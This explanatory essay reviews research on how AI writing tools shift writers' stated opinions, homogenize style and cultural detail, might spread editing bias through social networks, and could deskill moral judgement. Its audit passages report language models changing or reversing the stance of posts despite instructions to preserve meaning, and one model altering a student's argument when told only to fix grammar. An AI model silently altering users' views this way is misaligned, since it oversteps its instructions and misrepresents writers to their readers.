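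The average shift was smaller when the model had more input. It was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. Warning a separate group of writers about such shifts did not lead them to edit more.

### Why did another study find more neutral essays?

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 27 people relied on it heavily, while the rest used it mainly for information or advice, or not at all.

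A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The researchers randomly assigned who could use the model, but people chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. With only 27 heavy users, a few essays could also change the figure noticeably. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

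The difference between the two studies probably comes from the information the models were given. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the model always had the writer's position in some form, and its task was to argue for it. A paragraph that argues a case well tends to leave out the writer's doubts. The shift towards extremes was strongest when the model worked from bullet points, which give reasons without the hedges.

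In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the question was open, and people could ask for an essay without saying what they thought. A model that isn't given a position is likely to cover both sides. The studies also used different measures. Readers in the British study judged how extreme a writer seemed, whereas the American study had only three categories, so a confident essay arguing that "it depends" could count as neutral.

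The same manager could get both results. If the manager asks whether to mention the failed valve test, a model will probably give reasons on each side. If the manager asks for a message explaining why the test can wait, it may write a firmer argument than the manager would have. Researchers could test this explanation by giving every participant the same question and randomly varying whether the prompt includes the writer's view.

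Even a writer who states a clear view can lose it in editing. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They had three models revise the same drafts under various instructions, including one to correct only the grammar. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that tended to go in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

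One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was supposed to fix the grammar but changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

It is unclear how often this happens. The researchers compared essays using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Embeddings pick up style as well as content, so a large shift doesn't always mean a different argument. The models also had the expert's feedback, which could include requests for changes to the content.

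Abdulhai and colleagues also found different standards of judgement in peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference. They compared reviews of about 9,000 submitted papers, each of which had one review that a detector classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average. They focused less on the research's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce it or use it at scale. Differences between papers can't explain this, but reviewers who broke the conference's ban on AI-generated reviews may have been less careful to begin with.

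### How much of the writer survives a rewrite?

The evidence for convergence is strongest for style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. They measured writing complexity by features such as vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, differences in complexity shrank among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Among the abstracts, the decline had begun before the release and then steepened.

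Trends like these can have other causes, so the researchers also had three models polish 2,000 texts written before ChatGPT existed. They report that the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. There were exceptions, such as a rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, although that rise could be due to chance. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

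Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the core meaning of the originals. They rely mainly on embeddings, which gave nearly all the rewrites a very high similarity to the originals, and on their own ratings of 20 pairs of texts. Similarity scores from embeddings could easily stay high despite a change like the one in the self-driving car essay, because the two versions share a topic and most of their words.

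The researchers also tested whether rewriting hides a writer's moral values. They used Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had completed a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Software trained on the original posts predicted whether each person scored high or low on each concern. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.52, its predictions scored 0.64 on the original posts and 0.58 on the rewritten ones. The original posts therefore predicted people's values only weakly, and rewriting removed about half of the software's advantage over random guessing.

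The software's mistakes were also biased. After AI rewrote people's posts, the software more often judged that the writers had strong moral concerns. In a separate test on speeches from the US Congress, it more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The rewriting made the writers' values harder to infer from their posts but did not change them, since the writers had answered the questionnaire beforehand.

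Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found a similar loss with inline suggestions. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, and others got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

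The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas. People who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention family gatherings and joy, while unaided writers gave details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi.

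The leave request is the closest of these tasks to everyday office writing. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 83% of the emails written without AI suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for about 55% of the second group. With only 118 emails, these percentages are rough.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the email task to bring out cultural values. In a survey after the writing, the Indians and Americans differed on eight of ten values, even though many of their emails had become hard to tell apart. The researchers used the survey only to confirm that the two groups differed, so it can't show whether the suggestions affected anyone's values.

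### Can uniform prose carry varied values?

Uniform prose may do little harm if people's values stay different. Lawyers use nearly identical wording in contracts for clients who want opposite things. Standard phrasing can even help people be heard, because readers may take the same point less seriously when it is written with poor grammar.

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) found some support for the idea that AI-assisted writing makes people's views look more alike. They had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays and used GPT-5 to score the results. After revision, the variance in the essays' coherence fell by 68% to 78%, but the essays varied more in how many viewpoints they considered and how well they combined them.

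The effect also depended on the instructions. A plain request to improve the essay cut the variance in depth of argument by 47%, while a request for a stronger structure and counterarguments raised it by 89%. But these scores don't show which viewpoints an essay contained. The model could have added the same counterargument to hundreds of essays, making each one broader while narrowing the range of arguments across the group.

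Testing whether values converge requires measuring them before and after people use AI. Rahman and colleagues did this in their experiment on advice, where conversations with chatbots briefly shifted people towards personal interests. People moved in a similar direction whichever chatbot they used, but the researchers found no sign that participants' rankings of values became more alike. The advice participants wrote did not measurably converge either, although it reused words and ideas from their own conversations.

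By the final task, people who had used a chatbot varied less than those who had read a fixed text in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Part of this gap arose because differences among the readers had grown. With only 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence.

| Study | Style | Expressed opinion | Held values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Readers' ratings of clarity and tone | Readers' ratings of stance and confidence | Not measured |
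| Abdulhai and colleagues | Vocabulary, grammar and emotional language | For, against or neutral | Not measured |
| Sourati and colleagues | Writing complexity | Similarity in meaning to the original | Questionnaire completed before the rewriting |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Similarity of texts and variety of vocabulary | Choice of food, festival and public figure | Survey used only to compare the two countries |
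| Inoshita and colleagues | Cohesion and structure | Range of viewpoints and depth of argument | Not measured |
| Rahman and colleagues | Words shared with the chatbot | Similarity of advice | Questionnaire before, just after and one task later |

### What readers infer from uniform text

Even if writers' values stay varied, readers can often judge those values only from the text. They use it to form perceived norms, which are beliefs about what other people do or approve of.

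Suppose ten managers at the valve firm privately disagree about leaving out failed tests, but their writing tool gives all of them the phrase "focus the summary on confirmed results". A new employee who reads their emails may conclude that everyone at the firm leaves out failed tests, and might then do the same, even though most of the managers would reject that norm if asked.

Research on online comments supports parts of this argument. Hyun, Jung and Seo (2024) cite several studies in which comments below news stories made readers think public opinion was closer to the commenters' views. They caution that these were all experiments, which can make people read comments they would normally skip. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which comments also affected how much agreement readers thought there was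 about climate change, which can in turn affect their own beliefs.

False norms can arise without AI. In a 2024 review quoted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than those offline, which gives people a mistaken idea of what others think. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that AI assistance could add to this by making ordinary people sound more certain and extreme than they do in their own words.

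Such text can also change readers' opinions. In a follow-up experiment with 7,996 people, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and indistinguishable from zero for those in which it had changed this little.

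The norms that readers infer may also lean in a particular moral direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgements of 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans. Compared with the Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. The study did not test editing, but if models show the same leaning when they edit, readers could underestimate how much their colleagues care about loyalty. Simulations by Tsirtsis et al. suggest that a consistent editing bias could also shift the average opinion in a social network.

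Readers may learn to give less weight to polished text. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study did not know that AI was involved, and people react differently when they know. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers felt that AI disconnected a text from its writer's feelings, while others doubted the writer's expertise.

An employee who assumes AI polished every email would draw fewer conclusions about the firm from the managers' shared phrases. But the employee still would not know what the managers think, and a manager who sincerely objected to hiding the test would find it harder to convince anyone by email.

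## Can a small editing bias shift the moral norms of a whole population?

In a mathematical model of a social network, a small editing bias can move a population's average opinion several times as far as a single round of editing moves the texts. Nobody has observed this in a real population, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how much others' writing changes people's minds. Shifting a moral norm requires more than changing opinions, because a norm also depends on what people expect of each other.

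### Nine language models with similar leanings

The best evidence for such a bias is the editing audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which language models shifted the stance of posts despite an instruction to preserve their meaning. The team tested nine models from five families on 13 topics. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and bias was the score after editing minus the score before.

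The model families mostly leaned the same way on each topic, perhaps because they were trained on similar internet text. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, among others, and less favourable to atheism. Since it favoured both Clinton and Trump, part of the leaning may come from a general tendency to use positive wording.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of its edits. The two were only moderately correlated (r = 0.41), and on atheism the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits made posts less favourable to it.

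The main results leave out posts that changed sides, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. These reversals were common for some models and mostly went in one direction. The table shows the share of posts that changed sides with Gemma and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The models drafted the posts on gun control and the death penalty from single-sentence arguments, and improved existing posts on the other topics.

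| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

The classifiers mislabelled 10% to 13% of the human texts, so some of these reversals are probably scoring errors. Others are clearly real. One model turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, with a climate-hoax hashtag, into a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction". Another replaced "#AbortionIsMurder" with "#ProChoice". A writer who read the new version would notice that change but might well miss a smaller one.

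### How a bias can grow as it spreads

To find out what happens when many people read edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an original opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they read their contacts' posts and form a new opinion:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' posts

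The weight λ (lambda) measures how stubborn a person is. Someone with λ close to 1 barely changes their view, and someone with λ close to 0 goes along with whatever they read.

The AI edits each post before anyone reads it. If the writer's opinion is x, the post expresses this opinion instead:

m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the strength of its pull. If m is 0.9, every post moves a tenth of the way towards ν. In effect, everyone gains an extra contact whose opinion is always ν. A company can influence ν through its instructions to the AI, as the same paper found for a feature on X.

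Editing everyone's original opinion once would shift the average by (1 − m) × (ν − average original opinion), which the paper calls the one-off bias. In the long run, people's average opinion shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by this factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The bias grows because people absorb the edited posts and write new ones from a slightly shifted position, which the AI shifts further. Their attachment to their original opinions eventually stops the drift. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The factor is above 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so if m is 0.9, λ must be below about 0.47.

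The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using Gemma's measured edits instead of the simple formula. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

That maximum probably requires people who are unusually easy to influence. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 requires λ to be about 0.1 or less, which means that about 90% or more of a person's opinion comes from other people's posts. Few people are likely to form their views on abortion that way.

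### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people across an industry discuss whether firms should tell customers about every failed safety test. Their average opinion is 0.4, slightly against. Their writing tool has a neutral point of 0.8 and moves each message a tenth of the way towards it (m = 0.9). Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3.

The first messages average 0.44, a one-off bias of 0.04. Readers combine them with their original opinions, which gives a new average opinion of 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. The next messages, written from that new average and then edited, average about 0.465, which raises the average opinion to 0.446. Each step is smaller than the last, and the average opinion settles at about 0.476, a total shift of 0.076, or 1.9 times the one-off bias.

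| Situation (m = 0.9, ν = 0.8) | Average at the start | Long-run average | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| λ = 0.3, tool edits everyone's messages | 0.40 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| λ = 0.1, tool edits everyone's messages | 0.40 | 0.589 | 0.189 |
| λ = 0.9, tool edits everyone's messages | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.004 |
| λ = 0.3, one person in four uses the tool | 0.40 | 0.422 | 0.022 |
| λ = 0.3, separate community A | 0.20 | 0.314 | 0.114 |
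| λ = 0.3, separate community B | 0.60 | 0.638 | 0.038 |

In the first row, people end up slightly against disclosure, at 0.476. But the tool also edits their final messages, which average 0.508, so a newcomer who read them would think the industry leaned slightly towards disclosure.

The last two rows show that the tool reduces variety between communities. If communities A and B never read each other's messages and had no tool, their averages would stay 0.40 apart. With the tool, the gap shrinks to about 0.32, because the community further from the neutral point moves more.

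Differences within a community may survive better. If everyone reads everyone else equally, the tool pushes them all by the same amount, so the average moves but the spread is the same as it would be without the tool. The editing bias would therefore mainly threaten differences between groups, such as firms, professions or countries with their own norms.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The long-run shift depends most on how stubborn people are. If they gave 90% of the weight to their original opinions, it would be only 0.004, about a ninth of the one-off bias. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which covert arguments barely changed opinions, suggests that people can be about that stubborn when they come across a view in passing. People may yield more to colleagues than to a chatbot, but nobody has estimated λ for edited messages at work.

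The model also keeps each person's stubbornness fixed. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a variant in which people became less stubborn when their contacts disagreed with them, and people with strong opinions used the AI less. When disagreement reduced stubbornness more, the long-run average ended up further from the AI's side. When strong opinions reduced AI use, the average ended up closer to the AI's side, which is surprising because the AI edited fewer posts.

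Neither version allows for a backlash, in which pressure makes people hold their original view more firmly or move away from the new one. The legalisation of same-sex marriage in the United States suggests this can happen. Anti-gay bias fell faster in states that legalised it themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards, Inverse reported, although one of the researchers suspected that the rise had since levelled off. The study suggested, as quoted by Courthouse News, that a backlash is more likely when people see a law as "imposed upon the local culture". Users might also see a moral flag from a distant software company as imposed on them, but they are less likely to resist a rewrite if they haven't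 noticed its leaning.

The network is also fixed, but editing may affect who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes that most earlier research studied people who were already talking to each other. If politer messages kept people in touch with those they disagree with, communities A and B might not stay separate. Their averages would then move closer together for a reason unrelated to the AI's neutral point.

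Finally, the model places every opinion on a single line. A manager who wants to repeat the failed test before deciding whether to tell the customer has no obvious place on a scale from "against disclosure" to "for disclosure". If a tool tended to edit that option out of people's messages, an important alternative could disappear without changing the average opinion.

### From opinions to norms

Everyone in the industry could come to favour disclosure and still hide failed tests if each expects the others to hide theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm when they believe that others both follow it and think it right.

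Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, contrasts this with moral norms in a strict sense, such as the rule against harming people for no reason. People feel bound by these whatever others do. Other people's failure to pay their dues is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's own, but their cruelty does not excuse one's own cruelty. Bicchieri accepts that the line between the two may not be sharp, and notes that even people's personal beliefs about honesty tend not to predict their behaviour, which follows more reliably from what they think their group approves of.

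An editing tool could therefore weaken or strengthen a rule about disclosure by changing what colleagues appear to think, even if nobody's own opinion changes. It probably has less effect on rules that people would follow even if nobody else did.

People often misjudge each other's views even without AI. In a survey described in the encyclopedia, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

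Perceived norms can also change much faster than opinions. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the 2015 ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that this happened among both liberals and conservatives. In a separate experiment, some participants read that a favourable ruling was likely, and this shifted both their perceptions and their own attitudes.

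A default flag resembles the ruling in one way: every user who sees it learns that a well-known institution objects to a phrase. But a software company has no legal authority, and users might not take its flags as a sign of what the public thinks. Silent rewriting could only change perceived norms more slowly, through the messages people read. Nobody has measured whether flags or silent rewriting change perceived norms.

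Once expectations start to change, behaviour may change suddenly. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a popular theory that pressure to conform keeps people following a norm until their society passes a threshold and quickly adopts a different one.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a minority must be to cause such a change. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30, paired them up, and paid them for giving the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to insist on a different one.

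In the five groups where these newcomers made up less than a quarter of the total, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted the new name, and in one case a single extra person made the difference between failure and success. The researchers stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. The participants also earned money for agreeing and had no reason to care which name their group adopted, whereas people often care deeply about a moral norm.

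A writing tool could act a little like such a minority, because it keeps offering the same wording however often people reject it. It could also weaken a human minority. In a group of 24 people, six dissenters make up 25%. If the tool makes two of them sound like the majority, the remaining four make up only 17%, and minorities of about that size failed in the experiment.

### Values were diverging before AI writing tools

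The fear that everyone will end up with the same values is older than AI. Some modernisation theorists expected trade, technology and Western media to spread liberal values around the world. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They compared average answers to 40 questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience.

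Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable increased by 141%. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the overall divergence slowed over time. The researchers found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others.

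Global technology can therefore spread without making national values more alike. Unlike foreign films, however, an AI writing tool changes the wording of what people write themselves. Almost all the surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they provide a baseline for later studies but no evidence about AI. National averages also show little about whether firms or professions within a country are losing their own norms.

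If values begin to converge, researchers will need to compare heavy and light users of the same tools within each country. Otherwise they might attribute to AI changes that come from rising incomes, migration or politics.

### When models learn from text they helped write

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the AI stays the same, but companies train new models on recent human text, some of which older models have edited. In the worked example, a new model would learn from messages that average 0.508, while people's actual opinions average 0.476, up from 0.40 at the start. The new model's estimate of public opinion could therefore include the old tool's bias.

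*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could end in lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes so dominant that the alternatives disappear. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence, tells the AI what they believe, and reads the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. Users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told the AI. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

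Let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. If n × a × b is greater than 1, the group settles on a wrong answer with growing confidence. Otherwise, it reaches the right one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to settle on a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, so even millions of users may not make lock-in almost certain. If an AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, a would be 1/n, and lock-in would require b to be above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI's beliefs more than their own.

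The model also assumes that there is a correct answer and that users keep gathering evidence about it, which isn't true of many moral disagreements. It can explain how a group becomes overconfident, but it can't show that a norm the group shares is wrong.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website. Over about a year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, which fits the hypothesis. But when the researchers followed the most active users individually, the decline on their main measure could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

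The researchers call this early evidence, because something else may have changed around the time of the updates. The concepts in a message also only loosely indicate a person's values, since someone who asks for help with a school essay on religion may hold no firm view about it.

### Is moral variety worth keeping?

Variety in moral views is most valuable when the majority may be wrong. Qiu and colleagues mention the acceptance of slavery as a harmful belief that a population could converge on. A society can correct such a belief only if some members disagree and others hear them. A writing tool that makes dissenters sound like everyone else makes that correction less likely, even if the dissenters never change their minds.

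Different norms can also suit different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist George Akerlof's work on sharecropping, in which a farm worker receives part of the harvest instead of a wage. This arrangement rewards effort that a fixed wage would not, though it may look unfair because the worker, who is poorer than the landlord, shares the risk of a bad harvest. A tool that applies a single standard of fair pay could flag the arrangement without accounting for these trade-offs.

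On the other hand, some moral variety exists only because bad norms survive. If fewer firms think it acceptable to hide failed safety tests, customers are safer, with no obvious loss to anyone. The encyclopedia points out that discriminatory norms and corruption can last long despite the harm they do. If such a norm survives only because people overestimate how many others support it, a tool that helped them express their real views could end it sooner.

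Counting moral differences between countries can't show whether having fewer of them would be bad. In the survey data, national averages on homosexuality moved apart largely because acceptance rose in some countries and changed little in others. Someone who considers that rise moral progress would want the other countries to catch up, which would reduce variety.

How people come to agree also matters. If ten managers separately conclude that customers should hear about failed tests, their agreement is some evidence that the rule is a good one. That evidence is missing when a writing tool puts the same sentence into all ten emails, because the emails then reflect the tool's bias rather than ten separate judgements. A tool that moved every firm towards disclosure might prevent accidents, but the same mechanism would spread concealment just as well if the neutral point were 0.2 instead of 0.8.

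## Would writers lose practice in moral judgement?

Writers might lose practice in moral judgement, but the evidence comes from other skills. In several experiments, people who let AI do part of a task did worse when they later worked alone. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the same happens to moral judgement. The risk probably depends on how much of the judgement a tool takes over, and a tool that rewrites a passage can take over far more than one that only flags it.

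### Vallor's argument

Moral deskilling means losing, through lack of practice, the ability to notice and judge moral questions. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to soldiers who work with automated weapons. In 2015 Vallor extended it to everyday technology, in an argument with three premises.

The first claim is that moral skill comes from practice. Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first by copying someone who is already honest. They gradually learn whom to tell, when, how and how much. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) discusses the argument and points out that practice also needs feedback. A manager who hides a failed test and never hears from the customer again may not learn much from the decision.

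The second premise is that people need occasions to practise moral judgement. Vallor thinks ethics textbooks can't replace real decisions, and doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to do so.

The third is that technology can remove those occasions. If software chooses military targets and a human has a fraction of a second to object, the human gets little practice at deciding when force is justified, and needs that practice to overrule the software well.

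If all three premises hold, people who hand over moral decisions will get worse at making them and at supervising whatever makes them instead. Vallor does not claim that every technology has this effect. Whether a technology does is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and Vallor acknowledges that people in the 1920s had similar fears about the telephone.

The premise that moral judgement requires practice is open to dispute. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, raises the objection that people might learn moral judgement purely by thinking about it. It answers that good judgement requires sensitivity to morally relevant details, which people are unlikely to develop without experience.

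Teaching seems to improve ethical judgement. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* reports a randomised experiment in which a four-week course raised students' scores for ethical judgement about AI by 0.75 standard deviations compared with ordinary coursework. Part of the gain remained four weeks later. But the course included discussions of dilemmas, which are a form of practice, so the result does not show that people can do without practice.

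*Rituals and Machines* instead criticises Vallor's account for putting too much responsibility on individual users and designers. It favours a Confucian view, in which people become virtuous by taking part in shared customs, including everyday courtesies. On that view, working out how to address a difficult colleague politely is moral training, and writers lose some of it when a tool supplies the polite wording.

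### Four parts of an awkward email

Writing the valve email involves at least four things that a tool could affect. The manager has to notice that leaving out the failed test would mislead the customer, then weigh the customer's safety against the sale, put the decision into words, and be ready to defend the email as their own.

The table compares a flag on "leave that test out", a full rewrite, and a question such as "What will the customer assume about the sixth test?"

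| Part of the task | Flag | Rewrite | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Tool does it | Tool may fix or hide the problem before the writer notices | Tool hints, writer finishes |
| Weighing it | Writer, unless the flag gives a verdict | Tool may settle it without saying so | Writer |
| Choosing words | Writer, unless the flag offers a replacement | Tool | Writer |
| Owning the result | Writer | Writer, who may feel less responsible | Writer |

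Flags mainly spare writers from having to notice moral problems themselves. This could matter a great deal, because people who overlook a moral problem usually don't know they have. Someone used to flags might also take the absence of a flag as approval. If a tool underlines "old man" but doesn't flag the failed test, the manager could conclude that the rest of the email is fine.

This is a version of what the Australian proposal calls an irony of automation. The machine handles the easy cases, so people get less practice, but they must still handle the hard cases, where they need that practice most.

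Choosing words can reveal a moral problem. If the manager tries to write an honest sentence about the sixth test, they may find that they can't do so without informing the customer. An AI rewrite that produces "focus the summary on confirmed results" takes away that chance to notice the problem.

An AI writing tool may also give writers something else to blame. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, note that people often hand self-interested decisions to human agents to reduce their moral responsibility. A manager could similarly tell themselves that the tool wrote the email, even though they asked for the rewrite and pressed send.

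The Australian National University proposal describes another route to deskilling, in which people defer to a system that gives no reasons and learn to predict its verdicts instead of thinking about what justifies them. An unexplained purple underline encourages this, because the quickest way to avoid another is to remember which phrases trigger it.

### Do nudges make people less responsible?

Philosophers debated a similar danger in nudging before AI writing tools became common. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) considers a school cafeteria that puts healthy food where students will reach it first. Students may eat better while the food is arranged that way, but they don't necessarily get better at resisting unhealthy food. Bovens worried that constant nudging could lead to "infantilisation", in which people take less responsibility for their own welfare. A column on the economics site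 VoxEU describes this as outsourcing one's choices to somebody behind the scenes.

Bovens compared nudging to a teacher shouting at her class. Shouting works at first, but she may have to shout louder each year, and more children might have listened if she had never started. Writers who rely on flags might similarly need more of them over time.

The opposite could happen too. People who repeatedly eat healthy food may come to like it and then choose it elsewhere. Bovens regarded this as an empirical question that is hard to study. If people in heavily nudged societies turned out to be less responsible, the nudges might have caused it, or governments might have introduced the nudges because people were already irresponsible.

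Defenders of nudges reply that a nudge can weaken someone's reasoning only if they were already reasoning. Few students deliberate about the order of dishes on a counter. Leaving small choices to a default can also free attention for larger ones. These replies are fairly convincing for "old man", which the manager probably typed without thinking, but less so for the failed test, which the manager has thought about and ought to think about more.

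Bovens thought that typical nudges work best "in the dark", when people don't notice them. A flag differs from the cafeteria nudge because it works by attracting attention. His worry therefore applies more directly to inline suggestions and rewrites than to flags, since they can settle a moral question while the writer is thinking about style.

Bovens also offers a test of whether a nudge has really changed someone. The new preference should fit with the person's other preferences and last after the nudge is removed. A manager who writes "the engineer" only while the checker is running would fail that test.

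### Endoscopists after AI assistance

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer.

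*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in colonoscopies done without AI assistance, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was six patients per 100, with a plausible range of about two to eleven.

The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain its result. In a comment for the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI. The patients examined without the software may also have differed from the earlier ones.

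A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
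| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their result is uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which is a different measure.

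One possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, so they may have kept searching for themselves. If so, people lose skill when they stop doing the work, and merely having the tool available does little harm. The two studies can't confirm this, and together they make deskilling from this kind of software plausible but unproven.

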